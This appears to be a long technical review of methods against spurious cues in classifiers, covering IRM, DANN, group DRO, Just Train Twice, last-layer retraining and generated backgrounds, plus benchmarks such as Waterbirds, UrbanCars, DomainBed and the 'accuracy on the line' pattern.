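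Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that with k or fewer domains, a classifier can use only cues and still have a lower training loss than the best core-only classifier. For the nonlinear case, they constructed a classifier that nearly minimises IRM's penalised objective and gives almost the same answers as the core-only classifier on the training domains. In a sufficiently different domain, this classifier behaves like an ordinarily trained one on almost every example, and it is almost always wrong where the cues reverse. More domains help only if they come close to covering the possible variations. The same limits apply to V-REx and similar methods.

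These proofs show which solutions the objectives permit. A network may still find a better solution by chance, or because the core feature is easy to learn. But background, lighting and texture in photographs probably vary along far more dimensions than any dataset has domains, so IRM's guarantee is unlikely to apply to photographs.

### Hiding the domain

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) try to remove everything that identifies the domain. A first network turns the input into a representation. A second predicts the label from it, and a third, the discriminator, predicts the domain. The discriminator learns to minimise its own loss, while the first network learns to minimise

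label loss − λ × discriminator's loss

so it keeps what helps to predict the label and discards what reveals the domain. If it succeeds completely, the representation has the same distribution in every domain.

This should work well against between-domain cues such as a scanner's texture, which help only by revealing the domain. It may not remove within-domain cues. In case 1, half of the pictures in each domain are cows, so the background is +1 in half of the pictures in both. Neither the background nor the core feature reveals anything about the domain by itself. Together they reveal a little, since they match each other in 72.5% of the pictures from A and 62.5% of those from B. Dropping either one would remove this information, but dropping the core feature would hurt label prediction less, because the background is right in 85% of the pooled pictures and the core feature in 75%. DANN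 could therefore end up relying on the background alone.

Parascandolo and colleagues give the same explanation for DANN's failure on the spirals. The network can turn each domain's blobs into a single signal for the class. Both classes are equally common in every domain, so the signal has the same distribution in each, and the discriminator can't use it to tell the domains apart.

Another problem arises when label frequencies differ. Hospitals A and B, for example, have disease rates of 30% and 5%. A representation that identified every sick patient correctly would have a different distribution at each hospital, so DANN would penalise it. If the distributions must be identical, the model has to classify the same share of patients as sick at both hospitals. Its error rates at the two hospitals then average at least 12.5%, half the difference between the disease rates. Classifying everyone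 as healthy gives an average of 17.5%, which is not much worse than this best possible result.

DANN therefore does the most harm at the hospitals that most need protection from a between-domain cue. This may partly explain why Fomin gained only 0.4 points from it on malicious prompts, where many datasets had a single label. Equal label frequencies are not enough to prevent this harm. In the regression problem, the spread of X₁ differs between the domains, so matching distributions would discard the core feature, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out.

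A common variant matches the distributions separately for each label. It would discourage reliance on the background in case 1, which accompanies 95% of the cows in A and 75% in B. It doesn't require equal disease rates, but it assumes that sick patients' images look alike at both hospitals, which would not hold if one hospital saw more severe cases.

### Dog breeds on planted backgrounds

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, tested some of these methods on more realistic pictures. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of four dog breeds in front of six backgrounds, then discarded those whose automatically generated captions did not mention a dog. This left 3,168 images for each combination of breed and background they needed. All breeds are equally common in every domain, so differences in label frequency do not affect the results.

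In the one-to-one tests, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures of every breed share a fifth background. For example, bulldogs may appear mostly in the jungle and occasionally on a beach. In the test domain, each breed appears on a background that was paired with another breed in training. The exception is the medium-difficulty test, where corgis appear on snow, which is in none of that test's training pictures. These tests resemble case 1, since each background predicts the same breed in both training domains, but more reliably in one than in the other.

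In the many-to-many tests, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair. In the easiest version, bulldogs are on dirt and dachshunds are in the jungle in the first domain, and they swap backgrounds in the second. Comparing the domains shows that dirt doesn't mean "bulldog". But the rule that dirt or jungle means either a bulldog or a dachshund holds in both domains, so comparing them can't show that it is a shortcut. In the test domain, the two pairs of breeds exchange backgrounds, so the rule fails.

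The table gives average accuracy on the test domains. The first two columns of scores are for ResNet-50, averaged over three levels of difficulty, and the last two cover all six tests. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the averages and covariances of the network's features, and MMD-AAE matches the features' distributions more closely.

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many | All, ResNet-50 | All, ResNet-18 |
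|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| IRM | 75.6% | 68.3% | 71.9% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| MMD-AAE | 75.6% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 71.9% |

Every method scored 98–99% on new pictures like the training data, so all of them still depended heavily on the background. When an ordinary network was wrong, it tended to predict the breed paired with that background in training. For example, it often classified dachshunds in snow as labradors.

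IRM barely helped in the one-to-one tests, although it is designed to detect cues whose strength varies between domains. CORAL did much better, which is harder to explain from theory. One possible reason is that the shared fifth background makes up 3% of one domain and 13% of the other, so features that respond to backgrounds have slightly different distributions in the two domains. The ranking depends on the network. MMD-AAE was the best of the four methods with ResNet-18 but no better than ordinary training with ResNet-50. With ordinary training, switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised the average by 7.1 points, about as much as adding CORAL to ResNet-50 did. Lynch and colleagues did not test DANN or any of the gradient methods.

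### Planted cues in hospital data

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) mainly tested how well models predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The researchers trained models on patients from three regions of the United States and tested them on patients from a fourth, comparing ordinary training with seven other methods. Without a planted cue, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.879 in the new region, and none of the other methods did better.

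They then gave the models an extra feature that copied the label but was deliberately wrong for some patients. Its error rate differed by 10 percentage points from one training region to the next and was 90% in the test region. The table includes IGA, which penalises differences between the domains' average gradients and was the best method in the first two rows.

| How often the cue was wrong in training | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx | IGA |
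|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10% and 20% | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.400 |
| 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.726 |
| 40%, 50% and 60% | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.869 |

The gains were clear only when the cue was extremely strong, and even then every method ranked patients worse than chance. In the last row, the cue is associated with conflicting outcomes in different regions, and a model trained the ordinary way already makes almost no use of it.

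Better data for choosing the settings helped much more. The scores above come from models chosen on the training regions. When Zhang and colleagues chose them on a separate group of patients for whom the cue was wrong half the time, ordinary training's score in the first row rose from 0.305 to 0.678. IRM, now the best of the other methods, reached 0.733. They note that on Colored MNIST, too, most of the reported gains disappear if researchers can't use the test domain to choose the settings.

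More varied training domains also helped. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added label-correlated noise to each patient's recorded weight. When they doubled the regional differences in the strength of this correlation, the AUC of ordinary training rose from 0.388 to 0.556.

Finally, they made sex a cue for pneumonia in chest X-rays by changing which patients they included. In one training collection, 20% of the men and 2% of the women had pneumonia, and in the other, 10% and 3%. In the test collection, the rate was 5% for both sexes. The models weren't given the patient's sex but may have been able to infer it from the image. Ordinary training had an AUC of 0.640. CORAL, the best of the other methods, had 0.653, but the difference was well within the variation between repeated runs. Being male predicted pneumonia in both training collections, so this cue, like the background in case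 1, differed between them only in strength.

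## Finding cues and down-weighting them

The methods in the previous section compare domains without identifying the cue. Other methods try to find the cue, or the examples where it leads to the wrong prediction, and then change the training so that the model relies on the cue less.

### Recognising the domain

A domain classifier learns from labelled examples to predict which source an input came from. High accuracy shows that some feature identifies the domain, as it did for the X-rays, mammograms and prompts. Researchers can train the classifier on the raw inputs, or they can train it on the internal features of a model built for another task to see how much information about the source that model has kept.

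A domain classifier can miss a within-domain cue completely, as DANN's discriminator does with the background in case 1 of the two-weight example. Training the classifier on cows alone would reveal a difference in background, because grass is behind 95% of the cows in A and 75% in B. But a classifier that answered "A" whenever it saw grass would be right only 60% of the time, so the difference is easy to overlook.

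High accuracy in reading a cue from a model's features also doesn't prove that the model uses the cue. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) measured both how readable a cue was and how much it affected predictions. In one experiment, networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and stroke thickness matched the label in 95% of the training images. A simple classifier could read thickness with 80% accuracy from the features that an ordinary network used for the digit. That network's AUC was 0.88 on test images where thickness usually pointed to the wrong label. Müller and Berens then trained another network on data with more of the rare combinations of thickness and label. Thickness could be read from its features with 84% accuracy, but its AUC on the same test rose to 0.97. Measuring only how readable thickness was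 would have suggested that the remedy had failed.

### Inferring groups from a biased network

When nobody has recorded domains or groups, a network's mistakes can help reconstruct them. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a briefly trained ordinary network to split labelled training examples into two artificial environments. It chooses the split that makes the IRM penalty as large as possible for that network.

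Suppose the network in the two-weight example relies only on the background. Larger scores would lower its loss on pictures where the background matches the label, and smaller scores would lower it on the rest. Putting these two sets in separate environments therefore gives a large penalty. The background then predicts the label correctly for every picture in one environment and none in the other, while the core feature is right for 75% of the pictures in each. A method such as IRM can then easily reject the background, even if the original domains differed only slightly.

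If the network had relied on the animal's shape instead, the same procedure would have separated pictures with clear shapes from those with misleading ones, and the next stage would have discouraged the use of shape. The method therefore needs a network that has learned the cue and little else. Stopping training early helps if the cue is easier to learn than shape. After long training, the network may have memorised the exceptions and make no mistakes for the next stage to use.

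Later environment-discovery methods are meant to strengthen the first network's bias. One way is to multiply each example's gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, an example whose correct label gets a probability of 95% keeps 96% of its gradient, while one whose correct label gets 5% keeps only 12%. The network then learns mostly from examples that fit the cue. This still assumes that the network learns the cue first.

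Another approach is to cluster the network's internal features instead of using its mistakes. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these features carry the necessary information. The experiment assigned a colour to each of five digit classes and varied the share of images that had their class's colour. As the share rose, an ordinary network's features depended more on colour and less on the digit, and worst-group accuracy fell. Clusters of features can therefore serve as rough cue labels, but only when the network already relies heavily on the cue.

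### Looking inside the network

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes heatmaps of how much each part of an image contributed to a trained network's answer. It does this for a set of images and clusters similar heatmaps, and then a person examines the clusters and decides which rules they represent. If the heatmaps in one cluster highlight a watermark and those in another highlight mouths, the network probably has two ways of recognising a smile.

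*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on small datasets, most of which had only 10 images in each rare group. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, only 6 of the 30 images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. In a hair-colour task where the cue was the person's gender, it did not find the cue. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand, which is easier for someone who already knows the cue.

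In some of these failures, the clusters may have reflected a real cue other than the one Delzer and Bender had chosen. In the hair-colour task, the clusters followed the background colour, and in a set of tissue images they separated out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether these features were also cues.

Sparse autoencoders can locate a known cue more precisely. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained one on the features from a classifier's second-to-last layer. They then used a small set of images labelled for the cue to calculate how strongly each of the autoencoder's neurons correlated with it. Setting the top 1% of neurons to zero removed much of the cue's influence without retraining the classifier. On Waterbirds, 25 labelled images from each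 group were enough to raise a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3%. This is a stronger test than finding a correlation, because it shows what happens when the suspected neurons are turned off. But someone has to label the cue first, so the method can't find a cue that nobody suspects.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe*, look for unsuspected cues with a set of images that have only class labels. They collect images from different classes that the network assigns to the same class, on the theory that whatever these images share cannot define the class. Let v be the vector of an image's internal features. They learn a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix A, and project v onto the space that these directions span:

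s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

They choose A so that the network gives the same answer from s as it did from the whole image, while s stays close to v. They then retrain the network's last layer to classify the images correctly but do badly when given only s. If the network mistakes landbirds on lakes for waterbirds, s could represent the water, or it could represent a feature of the birds, such as white feathers, that is useful for most images. The method will probably miss a cue that causes no mistakes in this set of images.

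### Changing the weights of groups

Once every training image has a group label, training can target the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the largest of the groups' losses:

min over w of max over g of L_g(w)

Here L_g(w) is the average loss in group g. Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the usual algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it updates them by

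new q_g = q_g exp(αL_g) / Σₕ qₕ exp(αLₕ)

where α is a small positive number and the sum runs over all groups. It then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. Suppose that four groups start with weights of 0.25, their losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and α is 0.01. The first update raises the weight of the worst group only to 0.254. If the losses stayed the same for 100 updates, the weight would reach 0.68.

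A large network can memorise its training images. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, which gives little basis for weighting one group more than another. To counter this, Sagawa and colleagues strongly penalised large network weights and stopped training early. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a setting. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land.

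Balancing the groups is simpler. Subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images. Reweighting keeps every image but counts each waterbird on land about 60 times as much as each landbird on land, which again risks memorisation.

In case 1 of the two-weight example, balancing and group DRO both give the background a weight of 0 and the core feature a weight of 1.10 if each group is a combination of label and background. If the groups are the two domains instead, group DRO minimises the loss in B, where it is higher, and gives the background a weight of 1.10, the same as the core feature.

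### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a remedy that requires less computation, called deep feature reweighting (DFR). It takes an ordinary trained network, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on data in which all groups are the same size. This assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, since a new last layer can't supply a feature the network never learned. On Colored MNIST, the ordinary network had learned the digits' shapes.

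The table gives results on Waterbirds from Yadav and colleagues, who proposed the last method in it.

| Method | Group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8% | 91.6% |
| Group DRO (2019) | Training and validation | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Last-layer retraining (2022) | Validation | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| Generated backgrounds (2026) | Training and validation | 92.5% | 95.4% |

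All of these methods use ResNet-50. The scores of the two older ones are now mainly of historical interest. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has hardly changed since 2022, and the difference between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Results vary much more with few labels. Ahsan and colleagues compared their method with last-layer retraining and subsampling, using only 25 labelled images per group for each. The skin data are photographs of benign and malignant tumours, and coloured bandages appear mostly beside the benign tumours. The worst group is malignant tumours with bandages.

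| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Subsampling | Muting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% | 83.3% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41.2% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 27.7% | 74.9% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 52.8% |

Muting neurons was the best method in three of the four rows, but it was the worst of the three remedies for AlexNet, an older network, on Waterbirds. It was still the worst there with 200 labels per group, reaching 50.3% compared with 72.1% for subsampling. On ResNet-50, subsampling reached 76.2% with 200 labels per group but only 56.1% with 100, which is worse than ordinary training.

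### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no group labels in training. It trains an ordinary network briefly, identifies the training examples the network gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight when training a second network.

If the first network follows the background and the background matches the label in 95% of the pictures, its mistakes are the other 5%. Counting each mistake 19 times would balance the data exactly. Counting each one 100 times would make the background a cue in the opposite direction, because it would match the label in only 16% of the weighted data. The right multiplier therefore depends on the strength of the cue, which is unknown without group labels. JTT also gives extra weight to blurred and mislabelled pictures, since the first network gets these wrong too.

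Zhang and colleagues instead train the second network to give similar features to images of the same class that the first network answered differently, and different features to images of different classes that it answered the same way. The features of a cow on sand should then be close to those of a cow on grass and far from those of a camel on sand. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier method that used no group labels in training. On average over four benchmarks, their method was 3.6 points better than JTT and 0.9 points worse than group DRO.

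They also proved that, within a class, the gap between worst-group and average loss is at most a multiple of the distance between the groups' features, plus an allowance for small samples. At 95% confidence, that allowance alone is about 73% of the largest possible loss for a group with 56 images. The proof explains why closer features should help, but it guarantees almost nothing for a dataset like Waterbirds.

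### Labels for choosing the settings

Methods such as JTT and EIIL still have settings to choose, including how long to train the first network. Researchers usually choose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels. Zheng and colleagues point out that these labels also specify which cue the method should remove. Li and colleagues tested such methods on UrbanCars with a validation set that had equally large groups and labels for both cues. They used worst-group accuracy on this set to decide when to stop training, which a developer without group labels could not have done.

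A few labels may not be enough to choose a method's settings well. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, each rare group had two validation images, so one lucky guess raised accuracy on that group by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. In one hair-colour experiment, removing the cue at the network's first layer worked best on the validation images, but removing it at the sixth worked best on the test images. On another dataset, the settings they chose gave 76.6% on the test set, and changing only how they estimated the cue's direction would have given 81.1%. The problem is worst for methods with many settings, because trying more combinations makes it more likely that one gets the two images right by chance.

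### Two cues at once

A method can remove only the cues that someone has labelled or that the first network has learned. The table shows the drop in accuracy on UrbanCars, in percentage points, when the scene, the second object or both did not match the car. The drop is relative to accuracy on data like the training set, and a negative number is a gain. For JTT and EIIL, the number of passes is how many times the first network went through the training data.

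| Method | Cue labels in training | Scene wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Scene | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | Scene | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Scene | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
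| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| JTT, one pass | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, one pass | None | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | None | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Using labels for one cue reduced the loss from that cue but increased the loss from the other. JTT and EIIL removed different cues depending on how long the first network was trained. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the scene 82.6% of the time and the second object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

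Li and colleagues conclude that reducing reliance on one cue amplifies reliance on the other. But removing one cue may only have exposed the network's existing reliance on the other. Suppose that the car contributes 1 to the score and each cue contributes 1.5. If only the object is wrong, the car and the scene together outweigh it by 2.5 to 1.5. Once the network ignores the scene, the object outweighs the car by 1.5 to 1, although its own weight has not changed. The results for subsampling with scene labels fit this explanation well. Accuracy fell by about 36 points when the object was wrong, whether or not the scene was wrong too, so the network had stopped using the scene. When both cues were wrong, it did much better than the ordinary network, which lost 69.2 points.

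Using labels for both cues helps but can lower accuracy on data like the training set. The labels create eight groups, and subsampling each to the size of the smallest keeps only 1% of the training data. This accuracy fell to 71.1%, compared with 97.6% for ordinary training.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, needs a list of the cues and a way to edit each one, but it does not need individual images to be labelled for those cues. For UrbanCars, they swapped scenes and second objects between urban and country cars. All images, edited or not, pass through the same network, but each kind of edit has its own last layer. Another layer learns to recognise which edit an image has undergone, and its output sets how much weight each last layer gets. They keep the last layers separate because the edits can interfere with one another. On ImageNet, changing the texture of the training images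 left the watermarks visible, and the resulting network relied on them slightly more.

The method lost only 5.9 points when both cues were wrong, and its accuracy on data like the training set was still 96.7%. On ImageNet pictures with a stamped watermark, it lost 6.2 points, compared with 25.4 for ordinary training. But these tests favour the method because the changes in the test images closely resemble the edits in training. The method offers no obvious protection against a cue missing from the list.

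### Generating new backgrounds

Yadav and colleagues published the method with generated backgrounds in July 2026. One model finds the bird in each training picture, another traces its outline, and an image generator fills in everything else from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". Each picture gets four new backgrounds. The classifier first learns to give similar features to the same bird on different backgrounds, then trains briefly in the ordinary way, and finally trains with group DRO.

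The generated pictures alone are not enough. Without the step that compares versions of the same bird, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, below the 91.6% that group DRO reached without any generated pictures (see the table above). Leaving out the period of ordinary training lowered accuracy by about 4.8 points. The full method's advantage was clearer on MetaShift, another set of images with misleading contexts, where it reached 81.7% on the worst group, compared with 67.1% for group DRO and 78.3% for the best of the other methods.

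This approach requires separating the object from the cue. A bird can be separated by its outline, but a scanner's texture covers the whole X-ray, including the lungs. The method also still uses group labels for training and validation.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study compared five remedies under deliberately difficult conditions, starting each from the same ordinary networks. Eight tests used four datasets in two versions each, and every version had 800 training images, with only 8 in each rare group. The ninth test used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which the follicle's size was a naturally occurring cue for its stage of growth.

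Two of the five, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate a direction in the network's internal features that represents the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction from every image's features, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edit must have altered a cue, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

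The table averages the results over the nine tests. Every method except CFKD had the correct group labels.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average over groups in six of the nine tests. But Bender helped to invent it, and its teacher was a network trained on data with groups of equal size. The network is a reasonable stand-in for the human expert who would be the teacher in practice, but it gave CFKD information about the rare groups that the other methods lacked. CFKD also failed on one version of the tissue images, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

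The study's conditions put the two older methods, last-layer retraining and group DRO, at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining normally uses images that the network has not seen. Here it had to reuse training images, in most cases just 32 of them, and the network usually classified all of these correctly already, so there was almost nothing to learn. On the follicles, where last-layer retraining had 93 images per group, it raised the average over groups from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already memorised the rare groups.

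Delzer and Bender could run only five of the nine tests with group labels from SpRAy, because it gave no usable labels for the other four. Results with these labels were usually worse. RR-ClArC was particularly unreliable. Its average over groups on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the ordinary network.

Müller and Berens published their comparison in February 2026. They started with far more data, about 40,000 digits, 60,000 retinal scans and 100,000 chest X-rays, and then selected images so that cue and label matched 95% of the time. The cue was stroke thickness for the digits, an artificial image distortion for the retinal scans and the patient's sex for the X-rays. They compared balancing with methods designed to separate the features for the label from those for the cue. One of these penalises distance correlation, which is zero only if the two sets of features are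 independent. Another uses an extra network to estimate their mutual information. The adversarial method resembles DANN but hides the cue instead of the domain. The table gives the AUC on test images where the link between cue and label was reversed.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
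| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining balancing with distance correlation, which they had proposed for this purpose in earlier work. Most of the improvement on the digits and X-rays came from balancing, and adding distance correlation gained only 0.01 on each. It gained 0.08 on the retinal scans, but the score for balancing alone varied by about that much between runs. Penalising mutual information worked nearly as well without any balancing, but it took 501 minutes to train on the digits, compared with 3 for the combination.

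The two studies can't show which remedy is best overall, because ordinary training is the only method they both tested. Their results are compatible, though. Balancing did well when even the rare combinations had many examples. When each rare group had eight examples, creating new examples worked better than giving more weight to the existing ones.

How much the methods helped also depended on how strongly the cue correlated with the label. On the digits, none of Müller and Berens' methods clearly beat ordinary training when thickness matched the label in 85% of the training images or fewer. At 98%, the best ones raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. On the chest X-rays, several methods helped even at 70% to 85%, so a weak correlation did not guarantee that the network would ignore the cue.

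## What the standard benchmarks measure

Most of the successful remedies worked on data where the researchers knew the cue and had arranged for it to fail in the test. The most widely used multi-domain training benchmarks mostly contain no planted cue, and the specialised methods have had much less success on them.

### Ordinary training on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that many published gains came from differences in networks, datasets and tuning. They built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets, and ran nine methods on it. Ordinary training, when carefully tuned, matched or beat the best results on every dataset.

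Two of DomainBed's seven datasets are versions of MNIST, with coloured or rotated digits. The others are PACS, Terra Incognita (four of the camera-trap sites), VLCS (four collections of photographs), and OfficeHome and DomainNet, which show objects in several visual styles. DomainBed uses leave-one-domain-out tests. On PACS, for example, researchers train a network on three of the four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and test it on the fourth. They repeat this with each style left out in turn and average the four accuracies.

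DomainBed offers three rules for choosing a method's settings. The first holds back part of each training domain and keeps the settings that do best there. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and checks accuracy on it. The third uses held-back data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without such a rule is incomplete.

The first rule is the most common, and it can favour a shortcut. In case 1 of the two-weight example, it would reject a model that uses the shape, even one produced by a specialised method, because using the background gives the right answer more often in the training domains.

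Researchers still use DomainBed in much the same way. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, uses five of its datasets, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the first selection rule. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these scores for PACS. SAGM, the newest of these methods, looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

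| Method | Photographs left out | Sketches left out | Average over four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.9% | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 95.8% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| CORAL | 95.1% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| Fishr | 97.7% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| SAGM | 96.4% | 81.0% | 86.4% |

Some methods now beat ordinary training, but by only two or three points. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* also reports that both Fishr and its own method beat ordinary training on all the real-image datasets, though it used data from the test domain to choose settings.

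Gains can also depend on how much of the network is trained. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) had the best average on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, by roughly two to four points, when all methods used the same frozen pretrained network. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on the PACS photographs, the new method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. They ran this check on only one domain, where there was little room for improvement.

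Choosing the model is also still an open problem. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) studied which version of a network to keep by running five methods a total of 540 times and saving 51 versions from each run.

The averages also hide poor performance in individual domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that five of DomainBed's datasets have only four or six domains each, too few to meaningfully compare how methods perform in unusually hard domains.

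### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary training may succeed because harmful cues are rare in real data. The main evidence is a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models that do better on familiar data usually do better on OOD data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and camera-trap pictures, across many models with different designs, settings and amounts of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

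The models that do best on familiar data usually also do well on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. If they had improved mainly by using cues that fail elsewhere, they should do badly on OOD data. Some researchers therefore conclude that such cues are uncommon, and that raising accuracy on familiar data is the best way to make a model robust.

But the pattern only describes how models rank. Three models that score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data and 50%, 55% and 60% on unfamiliar data lie exactly on a line, even though each loses 30 points.

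Higher accuracy on familiar data can also go with lower OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. They proved a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under these conditions. Shortcuts can have the same effect because they give the model more irrelevant features to use in fitting the wrong labels.

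Several methods estimate a model's OOD accuracy without labels from the new domain. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these estimates fail on datasets where a cue correlates strongly with the label, which is where a warning would be most useful.

### When a benchmark can reveal a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, offer another explanation for the puzzle. An OOD test can reveal that a model relies on a cue only if the cue's relation to the label changes enough to lower the model's accuracy. Otherwise, a model that uses the cue will do well, and a method that removes the cue will look useless or harmful. They call such a benchmark *misspecified*.

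Let f_core be the best classifier that uses only core features, and f_all the best classifier for the training data, which uses the cues as well. A benchmark is well specified if

accuracy of f_core on the OOD data > accuracy of f_all on the OOD data

In case 1, f_all always follows the background, so its accuracy in a new domain equals the share of pictures where the background agrees with the label. The core feature is right 75% of the time in every domain. If the background agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test domain, down from 85% in training, the shortcut is still five points more accurate than the core feature, so the test domain is misspecified. At 70%, the core feature is more accurate, even though the cue's correlation hasn't reversed. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers,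 likewise says that the correlation must either reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

The same example shows how the condition relates to accuracy on the line. Suppose several models each classify some pictures, chosen at random, by background and the rest by shape. The models that use the background more often are more accurate on the training domains. In a new domain where the background matches the label 80% of the time, they are also more accurate, so new-domain accuracy plotted against training-domain accuracy forms a rising line. If the background matches only 5% of the time, they are less accurate in the new domain, and the line slopes downward.

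Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark is well specified. This seems to require that models differ mainly in how much they use the cue. Suppose two models both follow the background in half of the pictures and go by shape in the rest, where one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. They score 72.5% and 87.5% on training domains where the background agrees with the label 85% of the time, and 32.5% and 47.5% where it agrees 5% of the time. The model that scores higher in training also scores higher after the shift, even though following the background puts it 42.5 points below the 90% it would get from shape alone. A rising line is therefore a reason to doubt a benchmark, but the inequality is the actual test of whether the benchmark is well specified. That test is hard to apply to most real data, because nobody has a classifier known to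 use only core features.

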